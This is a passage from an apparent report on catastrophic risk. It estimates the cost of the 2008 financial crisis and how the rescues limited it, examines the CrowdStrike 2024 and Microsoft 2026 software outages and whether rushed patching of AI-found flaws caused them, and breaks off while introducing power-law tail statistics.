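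The panic then reached money market funds, which lend savers' money to banks and companies for short periods and aim to return a dollar for every dollar invested. One of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. The day after the bankruptcy, it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds within about a week. The funds cut their lending, and companies that had used these loans to pay wages and suppliers struggled to borrow even for a few days.

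Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007–09 crisis* describes two ways in which such losses reach the rest of the economy. Households can borrow less when their homes, their main collateral, lose value. Lenders short of capital charge more for credit or withhold it. In both cases people and firms spend less, and firms lay off workers, who then fall behind on their loans.

*Observations on the Financial Crisis* (Hennessey and Lazear, 2013) divides the recession, which began in December 2007, into a mild phase and a severe one. US output shrank at an annual rate of less than 2 percent in early 2008 and 8.9 percent after the September shock. American employers cut 8.7 million jobs in all. World trade in goods fell by about 12 percent in 2009, partly because families and firms postponed buying cars and machinery, which make up a large share of trade. Germany had no housing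 bubble, but its output fell by 6.9 percent from peak to trough, compared with 4.1 percent in the United States.

### Why estimates of the cost differ so much

The smallest estimates of the crisis's cost count only what governments lost rescuing banks. Haldane put this loss at about $100 billion for the United States, less than 1 percent of a year's output. The larger estimates compare actual output with what the economy would have produced without a crisis, which nobody can observe.

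Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) made the most detailed estimate of lost output in the United States, in *How Bad Was It?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They extended the economy's earlier growth beyond 2007 in three ways, assuming constant growth per person, assuming constant growth per working-age adult, and using official estimates of the economy's capacity, adjusted to remove the effects of the recession. They forecast a gradual return to each trend by around 2021, added up the shortfalls and discounted later losses by 3.5 percent a year. The total was 51 to 90 percent of one year's output. Record oil prices in 2008 might have caused a small recession anyway, and excluding the losses from that recession lowered the range to 39 to 77 percent. They summarise the results as 40 to 90 percent of a year's output, or $6 trillion to $14 trillion.

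Haldane's estimate for the world is $60 trillion to $200 trillion. He started from the $4 trillion that the world lost in 2009 and assumed that a quarter, a half or all of this loss would recur every year for ever, growing with the economy. He also discounted future losses, because people value a dollar today more than a dollar later. The total is then roughly

cost = loss in the first year × permanent share ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

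Haldane used a discount rate of 5 percent and a growth rate of 3 percent, so each dollar of permanent annual loss counts as $50. The $4 trillion loss therefore costs $200 trillion if all of it is permanent, and $50 trillion if a quarter is. The second result is slightly less than his lower figure, partly because the formula leaves out the temporary loss in 2009.

| Estimate | Losses counted | Trillions of dollars |
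|---|---|---|
| Haldane, US bank rescues | Direct cost to taxpayers | 0.1 |
| Haldane, world in 2009 | One year's lost output | 4 |
| Atkinson and colleagues, US | Lost output until the economy returns to trend | 6–14 |
| Atkinson and colleagues, US with slower growth | Lost output to 2023 | 10–25 |
| Atkinson and colleagues, US consumption | Fall in expected lifetime income | 15–30 |
| Haldane, world | Lost output, partly or wholly permanent | 60–200 |

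The midpoint of Haldane's range for the world's losses is $130 trillion, thirteen times the $10 trillion midpoint of the Dallas range for the United States. The world economy was about four times the size of the American one, which leaves a factor of a little over three. That remainder comes mainly from different assumptions about how long the losses last. The Dallas researchers assumed that the economy would recover fully, whereas Haldane assumed that at least a quarter of the loss would be permanent.

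Haldane's higher figure also depends heavily on the discount rate. At the 3.5 percent that the Dallas researchers used, each dollar of permanent annual loss would count as $200 instead of $50, and the $200 trillion would become $800 trillion. Even at Haldane's own rate, half the cost of a permanent loss comes from output lost more than 35 years after the crisis. No one can check such a figure, and many other things will change the world economy by the 2040s.

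### Was the lost output ever regained?

The United States had not returned to its old trend by the time the pandemic began in 2020. The Dallas researchers' forecasts required growth of about 4 percent a year for several years, but annual growth in the 2010s never went much above 3 percent. Their alternative calculation, which used professional forecasters' slower growth rates, put the loss at 65 to 165 percent of a year's output. This proved closer to what happened, although the researchers doubted that the crisis was the forecasters' main reason for expecting slow growth. The population was ageing, and productivity growth had begun to slow before 2007. If the old trend would have ended anyway, the calculation overstates the loss caused by the crisis.

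Research on earlier crises differs on whether output fully recovers. Atkinson and colleagues cite one study that found output returned to its potential level an average of nine years after a crisis began, and another that found a permanent loss of 1.5 to 2.4 percent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, which covers 24 countries over more than a century, estimates that countries eventually recover about half of the fall in consumption. In *After the Recession*, a Bank of England speech, Weale also found many precedents for contractions with nearly permanent effects.

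Most evidence from after 2008 suggests that the crisis did lasting economic damage. Research described by Brink News estimated that, without the financial shocks of 2007 and 2008, British output would have been 8 percentage points higher a decade later, with a similar shortfall in the euro area. One possible reason is that when credit is scarce, firms invest less in research and fewer new firms start, so the economy loses productivity gains that could have lasted for many years.

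Part of the lost output probably never came back, but nobody has established how much. If the world's shortfall of $4 trillion had shrunk steadily to nothing over ten years, the total loss would have been $22 trillion before discounting. Any permanent loss would add to that.

The crisis very probably passes the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. Atkinson and colleagues estimate that lost output outside the United States reached $8.1 trillion by the end of 2012, though they warn that the crisis may not have caused all of it. Together with their estimate for the United States, the total is $14 trillion to $22 trillion. Their lowest American figure plus half of the foreign loss is still about $10 trillion.

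The harm per person per hour was small compared with that of a blackout. A loss of $4 trillion in a year, spread over 6.8 billion people, is about 7 cents per person per hour, whereas GovAI's figures for a week-long blackout come to about $6. The total was large because the crisis affected most of the world and lasted for years. People who lost their jobs or homes lost much more than the average.

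### Did the crisis kill people?

Reeves, McKee and Stuckler estimated in 2014 that the recession led to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe, the United States and Canada. They extended each country's pre-crisis trend in suicide rates and counted the suicides above that trend, so their total would also include any increase that had another cause.

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues later found that the recession reduced deaths in the United States. They compared areas where unemployment rose a lot with areas where it rose less, and found that a rise equal to the national average lowered the annual death rate by 2.3 percent for at least ten years. The United States had about 2.4 million deaths a year then, so this would mean about 55,000 fewer deaths each year. Most of the reduction was among older people. Cleaner air appears to have been an important reason, because factories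 and traffic produce less pollution in a recession.

The two findings can both be true. Suicides are fewer than 2 percent of American deaths, so they can increase by thousands while total deaths fall. Comparing areas within one country cannot detect harm that the crisis did to all of them equally, and neither study covers poor countries, where a loss of income is more likely to cause deaths. But the evidence gives no reason to think that the crisis caused deaths on a scale comparable to its financial losses. The crisis passes the global catastrophe threshold for financial losses but almost certainly falls far short of the threshold for deaths.

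Much of the human harm from the crisis was unhappiness. Atkinson and colleagues cite a survey study that found unemployment reduces the well-being of the unemployed by five times as much as the lost income alone would. The study also estimated that the total effect on people who still had jobs was twice as large as the total effect on the unemployed, because so many more people worry about losing a job than lose one.

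### How central banks and governments stopped the panic

A central bank can lend without limit in its own currency because it creates the money. In a panic, it lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere and takes their securities as collateral, so they do not have to sell them immediately. In late 2008 the Fed extended this support to investment banks, an insurer, money market funds and the companies that borrowed from those funds. It also cut its main interest rate almost to zero and bought large amounts of government bonds and mortgage securities to bring down long-term rates.

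Many banks outside the United States had borrowed dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The Fed therefore set up swap lines with 14 foreign central banks. It supplied dollars in exchange for their currencies, and they lent the dollars to their banks. The Fed's loans through these lines peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008, and the foreign central banks repaid them all.

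Guarantees can stop a run even more cheaply. If savers believe the government will repay them whatever happens, they have no reason to withdraw their money, and the government may never have to pay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, raised its limit per depositor and guaranteed new bank debt.

Some banks had lost so much that loans and guarantees were not enough. Congress set up the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the Treasury used mainly to buy shares in banks. In early 2009 regulators tested whether the largest banks could survive losses like those of the Great Depression, and made the weaker ones raise more capital. Blinder and Zandi list the potential and actual costs of the American measures.

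| Source of support | Committed ($ billion) | Final cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 6,699 | 15 |
| Treasury, including TARP | 1,160 | 40 |
| FDIC | 2,913 | 75 |
| Federal Housing Administration | 100 | 26 |
| Tax cuts and spending by Congress | 1,460 | 1,484 |

Apart from the tax cuts and spending, the government committed nearly $11 trillion and lost $156 billion, or less than 2 cents per dollar committed. Several programmes had no fixed limit, so the true commitment was larger. Commitments like these limit harm at little cost when they work, because people's confidence in them prevents most of the losses they cover. If confidence failed, the government might have to pay out much of what it had promised.

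### What would have happened without the rescue?

Blinder and Zandi estimate that without these measures US output would have fallen by close to 14 percent instead of about 4 percent. The economy would have lost more than 17 million jobs, about twice the actual number, and unemployment would have peaked at just under 16 percent instead of 10 percent. They reran the Moody's Analytics model of the American economy, a large set of equations fitted to past data, with the measures removed. In this scenario, the Fed could still cut short-term interest rates, and benefits and taxes still adjusted automatically, but the government did nothing more.

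The yearly gaps between the two paths add up to about $9.7 trillion of output by the end of 2014. Based on the Dallas estimate of the crisis's actual cost, the United States would have lost roughly twice as much without the rescue.

More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the policies reinforcing one another. Without the tax cuts and spending, output falls by almost 6 percent in the model, and without the financial rescue it falls by 6.5 percent. Removing either one deepens the recession by about two percentage points, but removing everything deepens it by ten. Blinder and Zandi explain this with examples such as tax credits for house buyers, which supported house prices, reduced banks' losses and so made it easier for others to borrow. Such links are plausible, but their estimated strength depends on equations based on few comparable crises.

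Critics object that a model of this kind assumes its own conclusion. Public spending raises output in its equations, so removing the spending has to lower output. Blinder and Zandi accept that they could have produced the estimates in their earlier paper before the government spent any of the money. The economist John Taylor also argued that the effect of such spending fades quickly. In reply, Blinder and Zandi cite several studies that compared states receiving different amounts of stimulus money. Most found effects on jobs close to the models' predictions, although a study by Conley and Dupor found small or negative effects on private employment.

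These comparisons can test the effect of the stimulus, because states received different amounts of money, but not the effect of the bank rescue, because all the states shared one financial system. The evidence is therefore weakest for the measures that matter most in a panic. The closest thing to a test of those measures is an earlier crisis in which governments did much less.

### The Great Depression

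About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The Fed lent too little to save them, and in October 1931 it raised interest rates to stop gold from leaving the country. Savers had no federal deposit insurance until 1934. Haldane notes that the stock of bank lending halved between 1929 and 1933. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008), a catalogue of economic collapses in 39 countries, records a 29 percent fall in output per person. That drop is about seven times the fall in total output after 2007 and twice the fall in Blinder and Zandi's scenario without a rescue.

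The comparison supports the view that central banks can limit a crisis, but the two periods also differed in other ways. Governments in the 1930s were smaller, so benefits and taxes cushioned less of the fall. Most countries also began the decade on the gold standard, which tied the amount of money they could create to their gold reserves. Britain left it in September 1931 and does not appear among Barro and Ursúa's Depression cases, which include only falls of at least 10 percent.

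Saving a country's banks does not protect its economy if its trading partners stop buying. Canada had no bank failures in the 1930s, yet its output per person fell by 35 percent, more than in the United States. This is hard to explain if bank failures were the main cause of the Depression. The prices of Canada's exports collapsed, and its largest customer was also in a depression. Something similar happened on a smaller scale after 2008, when Canada's output fell about as much as America's without a banking crisis at home.

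### Why wars have cost more than financial crises

Barro and Ursúa define a collapse as a fall in a country's output per person of at least 10 percent from peak to trough. They find 152 collapses since 1870 in the 36 countries with the best data, with an average fall of 21 percent. The table uses their wider set of 39 countries and leaves out five cases from the late 1930s.

| Period | Collapses | Average fall in output per person |
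|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16 percent |
| First World War | 27 | 21 percent |
| 1920s | 15 | 18 percent |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22 percent |
| Second World War | 25 | 36 percent |
| After 1945, rich countries | 6 | 13 percent |
| After 1945, other countries | 24 | 17 percent |

The Depression reduced output per person about as much as the First World War on average, but the worst wartime falls were much larger. Output per person fell by 74 percent in Germany by 1946, and by 66 percent in Greece and Taiwan. The largest falls in the Depression were 41 percent in Singapore, 37 percent in Uruguay and 36 percent in Chile. In a smaller set of cases, the average fall was 27 percent in countries fighting a war and 13 percent in the others. The second group includes falls linked to epidemics, failed harvests and wars among a country's neighbours, so it is only a rough guide to financial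 crises. The true gap may be larger, because the worst wars often stopped countries from collecting data.

The American fall of 4 percent after 2007 is too small for the catalogue, and even the 14 percent fall in Blinder and Zandi's scenario would be below the average. A shallow fall can still cause large total losses if it lasts long enough. Haldane later estimated Britain's cumulative loss at up to 139 percent of a year's output, and in *What Can Finance Learn?* (2012) he ranked only the First World War as more costly. But output is a poor measure of what a war costs. British output did not fall during either world war, because it includes weapons, but household consumption fell by 17 percent in both.

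A financial crisis leaves factories standing and workers' skills intact, whereas a war destroys factories, railways and houses and kills workers. A bankrupt company's machines usually pass to a new owner, and when a debt goes unpaid, the lender's loss is often the borrower's gain. The blackouts in India and Iberia also left equipment undamaged. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* finds that wars since 1960 have lasted about six years on average, twice as long as financial crises.

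Intact factories make a fast recovery possible, but recovery can still be slow because firms that expect few customers leave their machines idle and stop replacing them, and people who are out of work for years lose skills. A crash can also do physical damage indirectly if a government can no longer pay for fuel, medicines or repairs. Its effects would then come to resemble those of Cuba's fuel shortage more than those of a one-day blackout.

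### What could exhaust the backstop

A central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency, but it cannot ensure that people will want to hold it. By 2008, Iceland's three largest banks had grown to around ten times the size of the country's economy, and much of their debt was in euros and dollars. When lenders stopped renewing their loans, the Icelandic central bank could offer only krónur, which few people abroad wanted. All three banks failed within about a week in October. The Fed declined Iceland's request for a swap line.

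High inflation would make a rescue harder even for a country with a major currency. After 2008 the Fed could create trillions of dollars safely because demand was weak, and inflation stayed at around 2 percent or below in the years that followed. In September 2022 the Bank of England was fighting inflation of about 10 percent when government bond prices collapsed and threatened pension funds. It had to buy bonds to stop forced sales by the funds, although it had been planning to sell bonds to help lower inflation. Its purchases were small and lasted only about two weeks. In a longer crisis, a central bank might have to choose between saving the banks and protecting the value of the currency.

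The second constraint is government debt. Loans do not help a bank that has lost all its capital. Someone has to absorb the losses, and the government can do so only if investors will lend to it. Before the crisis, Greece could borrow at almost the same interest rate as Germany. By 2010 private investors would no longer lend to it at a rate it could afford, and as a member of the euro area it could not create its own money. Greek output fell by about a quarter, nearly as much as America's in the Depression. The US government's debt to outside investors has grown from about 35 percent of annual output in 2007 to around 100 percent. Nobody knows how high it could go before investors refused to lend more, but the limit probably depends on how much they trust the government to control its budget.

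Governments may also refuse to act while they still have the means. The House of Representatives voted TARP down at first and passed it only after share prices had plunged. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act barred the Fed from emergency lending to a single failing firm. The Fed can now make emergency loans only through programmes open to many firms, and the Treasury has to approve them. Congress wanted to end bailouts, but Blinder and Zandi think the law left the Fed less able to fight the next crisis. Swap lines also depend on political goodwill, since the United States can refuse them to any country. Even a short delay can matter, especially if depositors can move their money before officials can meet.

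Rescues may also make later crises larger, because banks and their lenders take more risk when they expect the government to cover their losses. Haldane reports that the three largest American banks' share of the industry's assets rose from 10 percent in 1990 to 40 percent in 2007. Worldwide, 145 large banks received more than 90 percent of the support that governments offered during the crisis. Insurance against the default of large American financial institutions cost about three times as much in 2015 as before the crisis, which Blinder and Zandi take as a sign that investors had become less sure of a bailout.

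In 2008, countries that ran short of dollars could borrow from the Fed, much as Spain could draw power from France and Morocco after its blackout. The United States would have no comparable lender if investors lost trust in the dollar. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in trouble, can lend about $1 trillion in all, less than a tenth of what American authorities committed in the crisis.

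## Worldwide software outages: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Microsoft in 2026

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. On 12 November 2026 a fault at Microsoft cut off most users of its email service for almost 24 hours and caused problems in more than 70 countries. A software fault can reach every country on the same day, whereas a blackout stops at the edge of its grid and a country in a financial crisis can often borrow from a stronger one. The harm from a software fault therefore depends mainly on how many organisations use the product and how well they manage without it.

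### Why distance gives no protection

Unlike a power grid, software can fail in distant places without the failure spreading between them. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a bad update can crash computers in Sydney and Chicago within minutes of each other. Henan's small reservoirs failed together for a similar reason, since one storm filled them all.

Cloud services, which run on the provider's computers and reach customers over the internet, can fail in a cascade, as power grids do. When some servers stop working, automatic systems send their work to healthy ones, often in another country, and the extra load can make those fail too.

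Software companies therefore create their own boundaries by dividing their servers into partitions that should fail separately and trying out updates on a small group before sending them to everyone. But these boundaries also depend on software. In September 2020 Microsoft meant to send an update for its login service to an internal test group. According to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*, a defect in the release system sent it to all groups at once and damaged data that Microsoft needed to undo the change automatically. In October 2025 another defect let a bad configuration past the safety checks on Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network. The disruption lasted more than eight hours and affected Starbucks and Alaska Airlines, among others, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft restores Azure services after global outage disrupts major platforms*.

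### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer instead of a single program. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends Falcon new descriptions of suspicious behaviour to look for.

In its root cause analysis of August 2024, CrowdStrike explained that one type of description had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier descriptions accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. A description released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had passed the description because they were designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. The company released new versions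 of Falcon in stages, but it sent these descriptions to all customers at once to stop new attacks quickly.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been switched off, but most of those that had already crashed crashed again at every restart, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Many disks were encrypted, so technicians also needed a separate recovery key for each machine, and some firms kept those keys on servers that had crashed. At fifteen minutes per computer, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. Because thousands of organisations worked in parallel, CrowdStrike could report six days later that 97 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

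Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Delta took much longer to recover than its competitors because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego were monitoring hospital networks from outside. They later reported disruptions at about a third of the roughly 2,200 American hospitals in their sample, though they could not confirm the cause at each one.

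The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. About a quarter of these companies were affected. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, public bodies, companies based outside the United States, and harm to other people, such as passengers' lost time. The worldwide cost must have been higher, but nobody has measured it well.

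### Microsoft, November 2026

Users connect to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, through a gateway of many servers. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a defective fix on these servers. Under certain loads, the defect made tasks queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Microsoft had tested the fix mostly on weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. The servers ran with the defect for more than three months without trouble.

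About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, onto the gateway that Exchange used. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem. If 100 servers normally share the work equally and 14 are missing, each of the others carries 16 percent more than usual. If another 40 fail, the remaining 46 each carry more than twice their normal load.

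The real servers began to fail when American traffic reached its daily peak, and within two hours more than 80 percent had stopped responding. The gateway's partitions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault let it spread worldwide. Teams recovered early because it could switch to another gateway, which Exchange could not do.

Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each group of servers as soon as it came back, a problem grid operators also face when restarting a power grid after a blackout. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, which summarises Microsoft's incident report, engineers took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned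 it to the pool. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

The number of people affected is uncertain. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, writes that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes, while International Business Times reports that Microsoft 365 has about 430 million users in total. Both figures probably count everyone who has the service, including people who did not need their email that day, much as the 620 million in India included people who had no electricity to lose. If 450 million people lost email for 24 hours, they lost almost 11 billion person-hours, more than five times the total for the Indian blackout. But an hour without email does much less harm than an hour without power. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost at about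 $7 billion, or 65 cents per person-hour. GovAI's figures imply $6 per person-hour for a week-long blackout, about nine times as much.

### The other outages that week

Several other large American organisations had outages over the next few days.

| Organisation | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November, 4 hours 21 minutes | Network traffic overloaded old equipment |
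| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November, morning to about 18:30 | Software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November, about 30 minutes | Unspecified technology problem |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November, length not published | Unspecified technical problem |

The FAA stopped departures across the country after controllers began receiving inconsistent information. Deutscher traces the problem to a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, that disrupted radar data and communications with aircraft. Airlines had cancelled 9,132 flights by the end of the day, though according to International Business Times' *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, the ground stop did not cause all of these. Aircraft and crews were then in the wrong places, so airlines cancelled thousands more flights on Saturday.

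Payments at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, took longer than usual to go through. Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks also noticed delays, but only in transactions with Chase, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*.

### Did hurried patches for AI-found flaws cause the outages?

Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, and Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its own outage, although some people had suspected hackers or AI agents. A more plausible theory is that organisations were rushing to patch security flaws that AI models had found. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and NSA officials told Congress this in a closed briefing. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* attributes the report to three people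 familiar with the discussions, and cites an unnamed congressional official as saying that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Microsoft confirmed in July that AI was helping it find flaws faster, and warned that attackers were using AI too. Help Net Security's *AI-driven bug hunting fuels record Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Microsoft advised organisations to keep any delay to Windows updates under three days, because a couple of weeks would give attackers ample time.

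More fixes would cause more outages even if haste did not make any single fix riskier. Suppose that one fix in 100,000 brings down a major service. At 170 fixes a month, this would happen about once in 50 years, and at 1,400 a month about once in six. Shorter delays before installing updates add to the danger, because organisations have less time to learn from the problems of those that install them first.

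The evidence that patching caused these particular outages is much weaker. It is strongest for Chase. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the delays to software the bank had released that day. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also connected the bank's trouble with security patches. But neither official is reported to have said what was in the release, and Chase has blamed only a bug.

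Microsoft's defect arrived in a fix, but it is unclear from the company's published explanation whether the fix closed a security flaw. Microsoft installed the fix over several weeks and the outage came months later, so rushed installation is an unlikely cause, though rushed testing is possible. The FAA's problem may have come from a planned upgrade. According to Head Topics' *FAA Ground Stop Cancellations Skyrocket As US Air Travel Collapses* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, the trouble began when the contractor L3Harris installed at least one new router. L3Harris (2026) had announced in May that it was halfway through rebuilding the FAA's network.

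The cluster may also be partly a coincidence. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures are decades old. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, nevertheless blamed the outages on patching on a much larger scale than before. Hurried patching probably does make outages more likely, and it may have caused the one at Chase, but the public evidence does not support Clayton's explanation for the week as a whole.

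### How organisations coped

Many organisations could do at least some of their work without the failed software. During the July 2024 outage, teller computers failed in at least two of JPMorgan's New York branches, but staff kept the branches open and handled transactions manually, according to Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement*. In November 2026, NHS Supply Chain, which delivers goods to English hospitals, kept its warehouses and transport running and telephoned customers. But elsewhere in Britain's health service, some staff used paper records, some hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

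Other organisations could wait, whereas hospitals can postpone far less of their work. The FAA kept planes on the ground, which delayed flights but avoided a possible danger, while aircraft already in the air continued under established safety procedures. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for two days because lawyers need codes sent by email to file documents online, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*

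The outages also left the data intact. Email systems keep messages they cannot deliver and try again later. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages permanently lost. A week-long outage could have outlasted even the longer period. Chase's customers still had their money, and the bank completed delayed transactions once its systems recovered.

The CrowdStrike outage was limited because organisations used different operating systems and security software. The update could not crash Macs, and it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of the total. Few organisations in China used Falcon, so the country was barely affected. But the crashed computers included some at airlines, banks and hospitals, because large organisations were the most likely to buy Falcon. A comparable fault in Windows itself could reach more than a billion machines,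 although Microsoft normally releases Windows updates in stages.

A backup is useless if it depends on the system that failed. During the 2020 login outage, many of Microsoft's customers could not read its announcements about it because they had to log in to see them. A firm that plans to use telephones when its email fails may find that both need the same login service.

Customers can also take longer than the provider to restore service. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment and application services closed for the weekend while staff checked them, and had them all working again by Monday afternoon. In the meantime, residents could pay their bills at the council's counter.

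### What if the data were destroyed?

A crashed computer can usually resume where it left off unless its data is gone, in which case it needs an intact copy from elsewhere. In January 2023, contractors working on an FAA database accidentally deleted files, and the agency had to halt departures nationwide (Schaper, 2023). The interruption was short because the FAA repaired the database.

In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had copies in two regions, but both belonged to the same account, so they were deleted too. The fund recovered with the help of backups, including some held by another provider, though members could not see their accounts online for about a week. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, for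 which the government had no backup.

The most damaging case so far was an attack. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine and made the data on infected computers unusable. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. The only surviving copy of the directory that controlled access to its network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the malware arrived.

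An accident that deleted data at thousands of firms at once would be much harder to repair than the CrowdStrike crash. Each firm would have to find a clean copy, rebuild its systems and work out what had happened since the last backup. Firms with no usable copy might have to reconstruct their records from paper files and from the records of customers and suppliers. Attackers search for backups, so an accident is less likely than an attack to destroy them. But UniSuper's loss shows that a mistake can delete copies in two places.

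### What if payments stopped for weeks?

Modern payment systems have never stopped for weeks across a large economy. In November 2023, a processing fault at The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, delayed deposits at several American banks. It affected less than 1 percent of the country's daily automated transfers, which include many wages and bills. But the company's network handles about half of the country's commercial automated transfers, according to Fox Business's *Customers at major US banks hit with deposit delays*. If the whole network failed, the disruption could be dozens of times larger.

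Most firms could survive a few days without being paid. A 2016 study by the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median American small business held enough cash to cover 27 days of its usual spending with no income, and that a quarter held enough for less than 13 days. After two weeks, many firms would therefore be unable to pay staff or suppliers without credit, even though their money would usually still exist.

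People can improvise for longer than these figures suggest. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, people kept writing cheques that nobody could clear, shops and pubs accepted them from customers they knew, and the economy did not collapse. But the Irish could still use the notes and coins in circulation, and much of their trade was local. Online shops do not know their customers, and many people now carry hardly any cash. Governments could help by postponing debt and tax payments, but a central bank would find it harder to stop the crisis than in 2008, because its loans are of little use if banks cannot pass the money on.

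In 2023 Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This is about 650 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage and 500 times the estimate for Microsoft's. The scenario assumes that the attack widely disrupts business around the world. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre estimated the lost output of 107 countries at three levels of severity. The losses range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, and $3.5 trillion is their weighted average. Of the $3.5 trillion, the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

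No past outage is close enough to this scenario to test the model. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to cyberattacks, because it sells insurance against them. But the average loss of $3.5 trillion is not absurdly large. The world produces about $2 trillion of goods and services a week, so the average loss equals about 12 days of output, and the $16 trillion loss in the most severe version equals about eight weeks. The average loss is less than the $4 trillion that Haldane estimated the world lost in 2009 alone. Only the most severe version passes Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. To do that much damage by accident, a fault would probably have to disable several payment systems or keep a very large one out of service for weeks, and banks would have to fail to find another way to move money.

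## What past accidents can tell us about the largest possible one

The most severe of Lloyd's payment scenarios would cost $16 trillion, about 1,600 times the damage from NotPetya. No such event has happened, so statisticians can't estimate its frequency by counting past cases. But they can measure how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger, and extend that pattern beyond the largest on record. This gives a fair idea of how often accidents near the record size should recur. It is a poor way to find the size of the largest possible accident, because a limit far above the record has almost no effect on the data.

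### Power laws and the tail index

The tallest people are less than twice the average height, but the largest accidents can be thousands of times larger than a typical one. Above some minimum size u, the sizes of many kinds of accident roughly follow a power law:

P(X > x) = (x / u)^(−α)

The left side is the chance that an accident is larger than x. The exponent α is the tail index, and the lower it is, the more slowly that chance falls as x grows. Suppose that 1,000 accidents each cost at least $1 million.

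| Tail index | Expected number above $10 million | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 316 | 100 | 32 |

The index also determines whether the mean size is finite. If the index is above 1, the mean is αu / (α − 1), or $2 million for an index of 2. If it is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite, and the average of the accidents so far keeps rising as the record gets longer, because occasionally a new accident costs about as much as all the earlier ones together. Real accidents cannot cost an infinite amount, so a power law with such a low index must break down at some size.

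### Why data rarely reveal a ceiling

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events. One of its main results is that, for most kinds of data, events above a high threshold u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given that X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

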